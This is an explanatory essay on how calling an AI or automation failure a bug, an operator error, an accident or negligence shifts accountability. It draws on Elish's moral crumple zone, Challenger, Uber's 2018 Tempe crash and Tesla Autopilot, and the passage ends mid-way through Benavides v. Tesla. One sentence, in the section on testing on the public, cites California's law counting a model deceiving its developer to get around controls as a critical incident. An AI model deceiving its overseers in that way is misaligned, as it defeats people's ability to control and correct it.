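# How calling an AI failure an experiment, an operator error or misconduct shapes accountability

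## What the labels mean and what each one decides

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, the people involved soon label the event. The company may call it a bug in a product still on trial, while a manager may blame the employee supervising the system. Relatives of the victim may call it negligence, and a prosecutor may call it a crime. Institutions act on these labels. Employers discipline staff for errors but not for bad luck, and courts award damages for carelessness that they would not award for an unforeseeable mishap. The study of how labels and responsibility are related is older than AI and draws on moral philosophy, the law of compensation, and several decades of research into aircraft, nuclear plants and computing.

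### One death, four descriptions

In an invented case, a hospital is trying out software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A nurse sees each ranking and can change it. On a busy night, the software puts a man with a slow-building infection near the bottom of the list, the nurse accepts the ranking, and the man dies in the waiting room four hours later. During development, the supplier twice saw the software rank patients like him too low. One of its engineers wrote a note about it, and a correction was due in the next version.

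The supplier says a test version had a bug. That description makes its own engineers answerable, mostly to one another and to the hospital that agreed to the trial. They need to show that the fault was in the code and that the hospital knew the product was unfinished. The death counts as a finding of the trial. The engineers correct the code and rerun the old cases, and the trial resumes, perhaps within the week.

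The hospital's managers say the nurse made an error. She now has to answer to her employer, and possibly to her licensing board, and the question is whether a competent nurse would have noticed that the ranking was wrong. The remedy is more training, a second nurse on the shift, or a reprimand. The software can stay on throughout, because nobody has said it is faulty.

A press officer calls the death a tragic accident, saying the infection was unusual and no one could have seen it coming. Under that label, the hospital still owes the family sympathy and an account of that night, but nobody has to answer for a fault and there is little to repair.

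The family's lawyer calls the failure negligence and asks for the supplier's files. She has to prove that the supplier or the hospital owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused his death. The engineer's note, which was a routine record while everyone called the failure a bug, becomes her main evidence.

Nothing about the night itself has changed between these accounts. What changes is roughly as follows.

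| Label | Who must answer, and to whom | What someone has to show | What usually gets repaired | Whether the system runs again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment ("bug in a test", "beta", "pilot", "research preview") | The developer, mostly to itself and its trial partners | That the fault was technical and that the people exposed knew the system was on trial | The software | Yes, after an update |
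| Operator error | The person supervising or using the system, to an employer, a licensing board or a criminal court | That this person departed from the procedure and could have prevented the harm | Training, instructions, staffing; discipline for the individual | Yes, often without a break |
| Accident | Nobody, beyond giving an account of events | That reasonable care would not have prevented the harm | Little or nothing | Yes |
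| Negligence | The organisation, to a civil court or a regulator | A duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused | The victim's losses, through compensation; testing and supervision | Often after a pause, or under conditions |
| Recklessness, deception or intent | The organisation and the individuals who decided, to a prosecutor, court or regulator | What they knew at the time, and that they went ahead or hid it | Management, through penalties and dismissals; sometimes the permission to operate | Only if a court or regulator allows it |

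These tendencies have exceptions. A company may pay a family while denying all fault, and a regulator may order a repair without blaming anyone.

### Accountability and the ladder of fault

The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain what happened, and a forum, which asks questions, judges the explanation and may impose consequences. The nurse before her licensing board fits this definition exactly. The supplier's engineers reporting to their own manager fit it poorly, because the manager has the same interest in the answer as they do. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts Bovens's definition for AI and breaks accountability down into four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Labeling a failure tends to settle all four at once, before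 anyone has argued about them.

Whether an actor also deserves blame is a further matter. Cooper and colleagues follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom blame requires both that a person caused the harm and that the action was faulty. Fault comes in degrees, and the degrees depend largely on what the person knew and what a careful person would have found out. The death in the waiting room could sit on any rung of the ladder:

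- It is an accident if the supplier had tested the software on patients with slow infections, as any careful supplier would, and had found nothing wrong.
- It is negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or organisation would have taken, if the supplier never ran such a test.
- It is recklessness if the supplier knew of a substantial risk to these patients and went ahead without justification, say to meet a sales date.
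- It is intentional if someone at the supplier wanted the harm, or (in many legal systems) knew that it was practically certain.

People rarely accuse AI developers of wanting their products to kill. They more often allege intent in how a company acted afterwards, since a company can injure someone through carelessness and then deliberately deceive a regulator about it.

The supplier in the invented case had seen two bad rankings and put off the correction. A lawyer could argue that this was negligence or recklessness, and the answer would depend largely on how the engineer's note described the risk. Evidence of what a supplier knew is usually in internal documents like this note. An investigator who has already accepted "accident" or "operator error" has little reason to ask for them, so an early label can affect which facts investigators find.

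Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. Legislatures and courts have imposed it for some defective products. Under such a rule, the family would have to prove the defect and the harm it caused, but what the supplier knew would matter much less.

### Why blame goes missing in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to find anyone who would answer for harm. She named four barriers to accountability, each of which interferes with a different part of blame. She later returned to them in Cooper and colleagues' paper, which she co-wrote.

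The cause of a failure is hard to trace when many teams contribute to a system. The triage software might combine one firm's pre-trained model, a second firm's adjustments and a hospital's old records, with a different team responsible for each. Any of these teams may have introduced the weakness, and no team decided on the system as a whole.

Calling a failure a bug makes it hard to see who is at fault. If every large program contains errors, any one error seems inevitable, and the public accepts it, in Nissenbaum's words, as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable." Cooper and colleagues point out that what counts as inevitable changes. With better debugging tools, a bug that was once unavoidable can become a sign of sloppy work. Machine learning has had the opposite effect, because a statistical system will sometimes be wrong even when everyone has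 done the job properly. Their example is a skin-cancer detector with a tested accuracy of 94 percent. Its developers can say of any single missed cancer that they expected some misses. If accuracy then drops well below 94 percent in use, they can call the drop a bug, when the real reason may be negligence or a patient population unlike the one in the training data. Cooper and colleagues concede that "bug" may have been an obvious dodge in 1996, but the excuse is more plausible for machine learning and therefore harder to judge. A forum can learn from an expected error rate that some patients would suffer, but not whether anyone was entitled to accept that rate on their behalf.

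Blaming the computer hides the people who could be held accountable. Nissenbaum compares it to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which played a causal part but had no intentions. Ownership without liability is the most direct of the barriers to accountability. A software company keeps its property rights in the product but disclaims responsibility for what the product does, usually in terms of service that the customer accepts with a click.

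Nissenbaum's barriers explain why blame is hard to place. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989, reprinted by Princeton University Press in 2022), the political scientist Deborah Stone describes how people place it anyway. A causal story explains how a problem came about and implies who should deal with it. Stone distinguishes four kinds. In an accidental story, as Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* summarises it, the harm comes from fate or luck, like a flood. In an intentional story, a person or group knowingly caused the harm; the textbook's example is companies that put profit ahead of pollution control. In a mechanical story, a machine, or people acting like one, carries out what someone else set up. In an inadvertent story, someone acts on purpose but causes a result they did not intend.

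Most AI failures end up classed as inadvertent in Stone's scheme. That category covers both innocent and negligent bugs, since both are unintended side effects of deliberate work, so the ladder of fault is needed to distinguish them. The developer and the victim may agree that a failure was inadvertent and still disagree about whether the developer was negligent, which matters to a court.

### The operator as crumple zone

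Researchers in aviation and heavy industry have studied operator error for longer than anyone has studied AI failures. Their work covers automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A nurse who has accepted two hundred sensible rankings is likely to accept the next one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) collects related findings that people who monitor automated systems tend to become less aware as automation increases, that their skills fade from disuse, and that they do badly when they have to step into an emergency at the last minute.

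Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the moral and legal blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and the operator similarly protects the system by absorbing the blame.

One of her two main cases is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Brazil to France in 2009. Ice blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed, so the aircraft switched to a mode called Alternate Law, which gave control to the pilots and removed the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. For a time one pilot was pushing and the other pulling, and neither knew because the controls gave no physical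 sign of what the other was doing. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air reached 41 degrees, which the computer treated as an invalid reading, so it stopped announcing a stall. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the stall warning started again. Four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

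French investigators found a combination of causes, including the frozen tubes, the feedback the crew received, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports led with pilots who had lost "cognitive control" and mentioned further down that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish attributes some of this imbalance to certification. An autopilot officially works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers the handover between machine and human, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

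Her other case is Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the core, because they believed the system had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident "Primarily" to human error. Such coverage relied on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the federal nuclear regulator. The managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident, but had kept the reactor running.

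Elish writes that the operators' actions led to the accident at Three Mile Island and made it worse, and that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover. "Operator error" was true in both cases, but most of the public explanation stopped there and left out the control-room design and the unreplaced tubes.

Not every operator becomes a crumple zone. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to the manufacturer and its software. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned unless patients reported pain. The label "operator error" is therefore most suspect when someone applies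 it in the first days after a well-publicised accident, to a person who could see trouble but had little power to stop it.

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that the most advanced AI models can themselves become the crumple zone. When people say that a model has "gone rogue", they blame the model and overlook the people who supplied its data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles. Singhal's evidence is mostly the wording of company safety frameworks and statutes, so it shows more about how institutions expect to describe failures than about how they have assigned blame for actual ones.

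### Testing on the public

Some faults appear only when large numbers of people use a technology in ordinary conditions, so releasing it is partly an experiment to find out what it does. Singhal borrows Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer's 1994 idea of society as a laboratory, where outside evaluators and the public discover what a developer's tests miss and are themselves subjects of the experiment. "We were still testing" is therefore often an honest statement. It may also be an admission of fault, because philosophers have proposed that such testing ought to meet certain conditions, including consent, and the man in the waiting room had not agreed to take part.

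Calling something a test can also have direct legal effects. Under California's law on the most capable AI models, as Singhal describes it, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exception makes sense, because developers might run fewer tests if they had to report every successful one. But it also means that whether a deception counts as an incident can depend on who decides what was a test.

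An organisation can also make the opposite mistake and call an experimental system finished. NASA declared the space shuttle "operational" after four flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that it was still experimental, with anomalies on many parts on every mission. Because anomalies were normal, engineers did not see erosion of the O-rings, the rubber-like seals in the booster rockets, as the danger signal it later appeared to be. In January 1986 the seals failed and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew. The presidential commission that investigated told NASA to treat the shuttle as experimental permanently. Calling a system experimental before a launch is a reason to take extra care, though people who call it that after a death are more often making an excuse.

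### Mistake, misconduct and disaster

*Challenger* also shows that an official inquiry can choose the wrong label. The commission reported that managers had broken NASA's rules when they launched despite objections from a contractor's engineers, who were worried about the cold. The press concluded that the managers had knowingly gambled with lives. Vaughan began her own study on the same assumption, looking for an example of organisational misconduct, which her colleague Aaron Pallas defines as breaking rules or laws in an organisational role to further the organisation's goals. The definition covers airlines that fix prices together, but not a bookkeeper who embezzles from a school district, because the theft doesn't further the district's goals.

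Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she abandoned her hypothesis after examining the three most controversial apparent violations and finding that NASA's rules had allowed what the managers did. She concluded that the Challenger launch was a mistake and not misconduct. Over the years, engineers had redefined each new piece of damage as acceptable, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. Her 1999 review, *The Dark Side of Organizations*, extends the argument to organisations in general and treats mistake, misconduct and disaster as products of their ordinary workings. In this scheme, the label "disaster" describes the scale and public character of the loss and leaves open whether anyone broke a rule.

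If misconduct means breaking rules, as in Vaughan's distinction, an organisation with lax rules can do great harm without committing any. This matters for AI companies because many of them write their own safety rules. Such an organisation could still be found negligent, because a court asks what a reasonable organisation would have done, and following an unreasonable rule is a poor defence.

The commission mostly blamed individual managers, and this affected NASA's response. NASA transferred those managers or let them retire early, and it rewrote procedures. Seventeen years after *Challenger*, it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, because of foam debris, another problem it had long tolerated. The investigating board found that the organisational causes of *Challenger* were still in place. Vaughan worked on that board's staff, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation. The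 commission's diagnosis was also not the only reason NASA failed again. NASA never gave its new safety office the authority the commission had asked for, and later budget decisions in Washington undid other reforms.

Labels are hard to judge mainly because they can be accurate, self-serving or both. The triage software did contain a bug, and calling the failure a bug also suited the supplier. A label isn't false just because the speaker gains from it, so it has to be checked against what investigators found in the logs, design documents and internal messages. Investigators can also be wrong, and in the *Challenger* case they were too harsh. Vaughan could correct them because the commission had the power to demand NASA's records and later deposited them in the National Archives. But after most AI failures, the company that chose the label also holds the records.

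## Uber's fatal test crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, a 44-year-old Uber employee, sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, the person who watches the road and takes over if the software fails.

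In this case, outsiders did get the company's records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's data logs, the video from inside it and Uber's policies. People who blame Vasquez and people who blame Uber have both since used the findings in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

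### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and the car was doing 44 mph. No sensor failed. The trouble lay in how the software interpreted what the sensors picked up. It put each object in a category (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted the object's path from the category and its earlier positions. Whenever the category changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again. It also had no built-in expectation that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the logs:

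| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
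| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and because it kept discarding her earlier positions, it never detected that she was crossing. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds there was no room.

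The software then held off braking for one second. Uber's engineers had deliberately built in this delay for hazards that called for hard braking (more than about 0.7 g), because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator that the second had started. When the second ended, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently. Vasquez therefore got her first warning 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

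Volvo sells the XC90 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber's setup switched them off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. With the factory braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and it had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

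Before the drive, Vasquez had put her personal phone at the bottom of the centre console, and records show it streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down toward that spot, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She told NTSB investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet logged no input from her during the 19 minutes the car had been driving itself before the crash.

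### One operator, and few other safeguards

Uber originally put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual the software did. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler, and it told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez had started training as a note-taker and switched to the combined job that October. By the night of the crash she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

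Uber banned phone use at the wheel and could dismiss operators for it. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the footage, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

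Uber had no safety division. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager without any experience in safety management. Uber expected jaywalkers and trained its operators to watch for them, partly with motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely. But Uber had not designed the software to account for them, although its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

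Arizona required little of companies testing self-driving cars. Its governor's 2015 executive order required only that somebody, inside or outside the vehicle, be able to direct its movement if necessary. In December 2016, after a dispute had stopped Uber's tests in California, Arizona's transportation department welcomed the company and said that it needed no special permit, according to BTW Media (2026). Under a second order, issued 17 days before the crash, developers had to state in writing that their cars met certain conditions, but only if they tested with nobody inside. Uber had an operator in every car, so it did not have to submit a statement. California required a permit, operator training and earlier testing under controlled conditions. In Tempe, the state relied mostly on the safety driver, who was also Uber's main defence in an emergency, to protect the public.

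### How one report supports two readings

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against "automation complacency", the decline in attention among people who supervise a reliable machine. The agency attributed all three failures to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight and the conduct of Herzberg, who had crossed outside a crosswalk with a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment.

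The operator-error reading is based on the NTSB's calculation that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking, and probably would have avoided her or at least hit her more slowly. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on she was in plain view. The organisational reading is based on the report's next finding, which calls Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency." Uber had given Vasquez a job that people are known to do badly and had not protected anyone against the result.

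These findings are compatible. The first identifies an action that would probably have prevented this crash, and the second explains why a crash like it was likely sooner or later. The report's format gives the first more prominence, but its recommendations give more weight to the second. None of the six was aimed at safety drivers. Two went to the federal vehicle regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor-vehicle officials and one to Uber.

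The human-factors expert Marc Green finds the NTSB's ranking of causes indefensible. The NTSB does not assign blame, but Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that most readers will take "probable cause" to mean blame. He suspects that the agency followed an old convention in transport safety that treats the last event as the probable cause. By that test, he points out, Herzberg's walking into the car's path and the software's failure to identify her qualify as much as Vasquez's inattention does. The software's errors are indeed missing from the list of causes, although the NTSB covered them elsewhere as limitations that Uber should have planned for.

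The NTSB accepted that Uber's system was still in development and that errors were to be expected, but concluded that Uber therefore needed more backups than usual, since it was testing among people who could be hurt. Uber had instead switched off the car's factory-installed automatic braking, removed the second operator and decided that its system would not brake hard to reduce the impact of an unavoidable crash. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, rejected the word "accident." He wrote that people might use it because such cars were still being tested, but that this crash had been "predictable and avoidable."

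### What happened to each party

Uber halted its road tests everywhere the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state. The company settled with Herzberg's family soon afterwards (Fortune, 2019) and so avoided a civil trial over whether it had been negligent. In May 2018 it closed its Tempe operation and laid off Vasquez, whom it had already suspended.

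On December 20, 2018, nine months after Herzberg's death, Uber resumed road testing with a permit from Pennsylvania, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Engineers had removed the one-second delay, made the software retain an object's earlier positions and allowed for people crossing mid-block. They had also kept Volvo's emergency braking on by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and working out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. The incompatibility that had justified switching off Volvo's braking was real, but Uber had been able to fix it. Uber's simulation indicated that the revised software would have braked in time to avoid hitting Herzberg.

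Uber diagnosed the failure, repaired the system and resumed testing before any prosecutor announced a decision and 11 months before the NTSB adopted its findings.

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Because of this conflict of interest, its prosecutors passed the charging decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, so nobody outside her office can tell whether she thought the evidence was weak or that Arizona's criminal law did not cover conduct like Uber's. Clearing Uber removed the conflict, so she sent the case back to Maricopa County to consider other charges. She also recommended an expert analysis of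 the crash video, because she doubted that it showed what a driver could have seen that night.

Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to the law-journal post *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She had told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere," NHPR reported in *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). On July 28, 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. It left open the amount and whether the offence would finally count as a felony or a misdemeanour. The county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, said in a statement carried by BusinessLIVE (2023) that Vasquez "was responsible for the operation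 of a vehicle on our city streets."

The plea reduced the charge against Vasquez from negligent homicide to endangerment. Under Arizona law, endangerment requires recklessness, a more serious degree of fault than the criminal negligence required for negligent homicide. It is still the lesser offence because it does not hold the defendant responsible for a death. The plea is weak evidence of what Vasquez was thinking, since both sides were bargaining to avoid a trial.

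By then Uber had sold the unit that ran the test, the Advanced Technologies Group, to Aurora, another self-driving developer, in a deal that closed in January 2021, according to BTW Media. No court or regulator had ordered the sale. The NTSB closed its recommendation to the unit in 2024, but in July 2026 the federal regulator still had not carried out the two recommendations it had received, which were to make developers submit safety assessments before road tests and to evaluate those assessments. Arizona had changed nothing by the time the NTSB reported, and other companies could still test there as Uber had. Arizona's later statutes give officials more power to act against unsafe vehicles, but BTW Media found no sign that they require the expert review before testing that the NTSB had asked for. The City of Tempe had removed a brick pattern on the median that looked like a footpath and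 put rocks in its place.

### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Critics of the prosecution say that Vasquez was a moral crumple zone, an operator who absorbed the blame for a system she barely controlled. They have a good deal of evidence. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, though Uber had chosen the software's limits, the one-second delay, the lack of an alert and the staffing. Its managers had months to reconsider those choices, far longer than the few seconds Vasquez had to react. Green argues that nobody could have watched the same dull road attentively through 73 circuits, and cites an Uber whistleblower who told police that the company had set Vasquez up to fail.

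The case for holding Vasquez responsible is that she neglected her central duty. Uber had trained her for three weeks to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and her foot over the brake, and had told her not to use a phone. Arizona law also forbids drivers to watch television. Unlike the Air France pilots in Elish's study, who were struggling with confusing instruments, Vasquez had working brakes and a clear view of the road. Her phone began streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so it is hard to argue that boredom on that trip caused her inattention. Complacency after dozens of uneventful runs may still explain why she thought streaming was safe.

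Green goes further and claims that the operator's looking away made no difference, because very few supervisors of a reliable self-driving car would have avoided Herzberg even with their eyes on the road. He has a point about the evidence, since the NTSB estimated how an attentive driver would have reacted, and someone who has been passively supervising a car for 19 minutes may react more slowly. The officer in the police visibility test also had an easier task, because he was driving at 5 mph and knew that there would be a pedestrian. But "no difference" is too strong, because even late braking would have reduced the speed at which the car hit Herzberg.

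Vasquez fits Elish's term only in part. She had enough control to deserve some of the blame, and a prosecutor could reasonably call her conduct a breach of duty, but she did not control how much depended on her. With a second operator beside her or Volvo's braking switched on, she might only have lost her job, as nine of her colleagues had for similar lapses. Those dismissals are also evidence that Uber was negligent, because they show that the company knew its operators used their phones when it left them to work alone. Uber put the second operator back nine months after the crash, a change that required no new technology.

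## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: a beta product on public roads

Tesla relies on its customers to supervise its driving software, whereas Uber hired and trained the people who supervised its test cars. Autopilot, the driver-assistance package that Tesla released in October 2015, combines Autosteer, which holds the lane, with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. It is a Level 2 system on the 0-to-5 scale of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), so the driver must watch the road throughout and correct the system's mistakes. Full Self-Driving, a more expensive package that also works on city streets, needs the same supervision.

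### The customer as test driver

In May 2016 Joshua Brown, a Tesla enthusiast, died near Williston, Florida, when his Model S ran under a white truck that was crossing the highway. Autopilot was on, and neither it nor Brown braked. Tesla announced the crash weeks later in a blog post titled "A tragic loss". The company described Autopilot as "in a public beta phase", the software industry's term for a version that users test before it is finished. It added that the driver alone remained responsible for driving safely.

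Together, these statements left Tesla with little responsibility for the crash. The first presented the missed truck as an expected fault, and the second made catching it Brown's job. Both statements were largely true. But while Brown had chosen to use Autopilot, the other people on the highway had not agreed to take part in a trial. Some competitors rejected testing on customers. Cadillac's David Caldwell, explaining why the company had delayed its own system, said that it would not "beta test" with customers.

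The social scientist Stilgoe, in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, accepts that new technologies are social experiments and asks who learns from them. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had described the cars as a network in which "when one car learns something, they all learn it." Stilgoe calls this a privatisation of learning, because drivers produce the data on public roads while the company keeps it and decides what it means. When Consumer Reports called for a moratorium on Autopilot, Tesla replied that it made decisions from "real-world data, not speculation by media", but outsiders could not examine that data. Crash investigators depended on what Tesla volunteered, and they could establish that Brown's car had not detected the truck but not why it had failed to.

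Stilgoe's best evidence comes from California, where companies testing self-driving cars must report how often a human has to take over. Tesla said its customers had driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot by the end of 2016. Its report to the state for that year covered four test cars and 550 miles, with a human taking over about every three miles. The report did not cover the far larger trial involving Tesla's customers, because they counted as ordinary drivers.

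Tesla learned from Brown's death. Within months it had updated the software to require more frequent touches on the steering wheel and to lock inattentive drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip. The updated software also relied more on radar, which is better than a camera at picking out a white truck against a bright sky. Brown's family did not blame Tesla and said that his death had led to improvements. Stilgoe objects that only Tesla could judge whether these changes were enough. He wants carmakers to share crash data much as airlines do.

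### From "read the manual" to a recall

Two federal agencies investigated Brown's death. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, closed its investigation in January 2017 without seeking one. It assessed Autopilot as a set of separate parts. It noted that the automatic emergency braking was designed for rear-end collisions, so a truck crossing the road was outside the system's "expected performance capabilities". The agency mainly recommended that drivers read their manuals. Stilgoe suggests that it might have framed the case differently if the crash had killed a pedestrian or another driver.

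The NTSB, which had no power to order a recall, went further that September. Its investigators calculated that Brown would have had at least ten seconds to react to the truck, and found that his hands had been off the wheel for 37 of his 37½ minutes on Autopilot. He touched the wheel eight times when the car prompted him, which was enough to keep the system running. The NTSB's statement of probable cause therefore included Autopilot's "operational design", which had let Brown stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Both agencies accepted that Brown was inattentive, but they differed over whether Tesla should have designed the car for drivers like him.

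NHTSA later moved toward the NTSB's position. It opened a new investigation in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had struck parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall about two million cars in the United States, though it disputed NHTSA's analysis. It carried out the recall remotely, through a software update with more prominent alerts and stricter checks on drivers. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it described a mismatch between a "weak driver engagement system" and Autopilot's "permissive operating capabilities". Because crashes had continued, it opened another investigation at the same time into whether the update had worked.

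The recall was technically similar to the 2016 updates but legally different, because it put a safety defect on the public record and let a regulator check the repair. Calling a product "beta" did not exempt it from recall. In February 2023 Tesla had recalled about 363,000 cars because their software, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, could break traffic laws at intersections. NHTSA opened further investigations of Full Self-Driving in October 2024, over crashes in poor visibility, and in October 2025, over traffic violations such as running red lights.

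Not every investigation has pointed to the design. In 2026 the NTSB examined a crash in which a Model 3 ran into a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old grandmother. The driver "overrode" the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. By October Tesla also faced an investigation into a claim that its robotaxis were speeding in school zones.

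### Does Autopilot save lives?

Tesla's broadest defence is that Autopilot prevents more deaths than it causes. After the editor of Fortune criticised the company for not disclosing Brown's death sooner, Musk told him to "do the bloody math", writing that more than a million people die on the world's roads each year and that universal use of Autopilot would have saved about half of them. If that were true, withdrawing Autopilot after each death would be a serious mistake. Tesla has since published regular safety reports in which cars on Autopilot travel several times as far between crashes as the average American car.

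Critics mainly object that these figures compare different kinds of driving. Drivers have mostly used Autopilot on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets, while the national average covers every road and many older cars. If people crashed once every four million miles on highways and once every million miles overall, a system that was used only on highways and added no safety would look four times as safe as the average driver. Drivers also tend to take over when conditions get difficult, so the statistics measure the software together with the person correcting it. A fair test would compare similar cars and drivers on the same roads, with and without Autopilot, and Tesla holds most of the data needed for it.

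Stilgoe adds that we cannot use an average to decide how to distribute the risk. Even if Autopilot saved lives overall, it could cause new kinds of crashes, and some of the victims would be people who never chose to use it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, a commute of about 100 miles. He was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Autopilot was on and had limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62. He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

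The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out many undisputed facts. McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He admitted that he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, and that stopping at signs was his job. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

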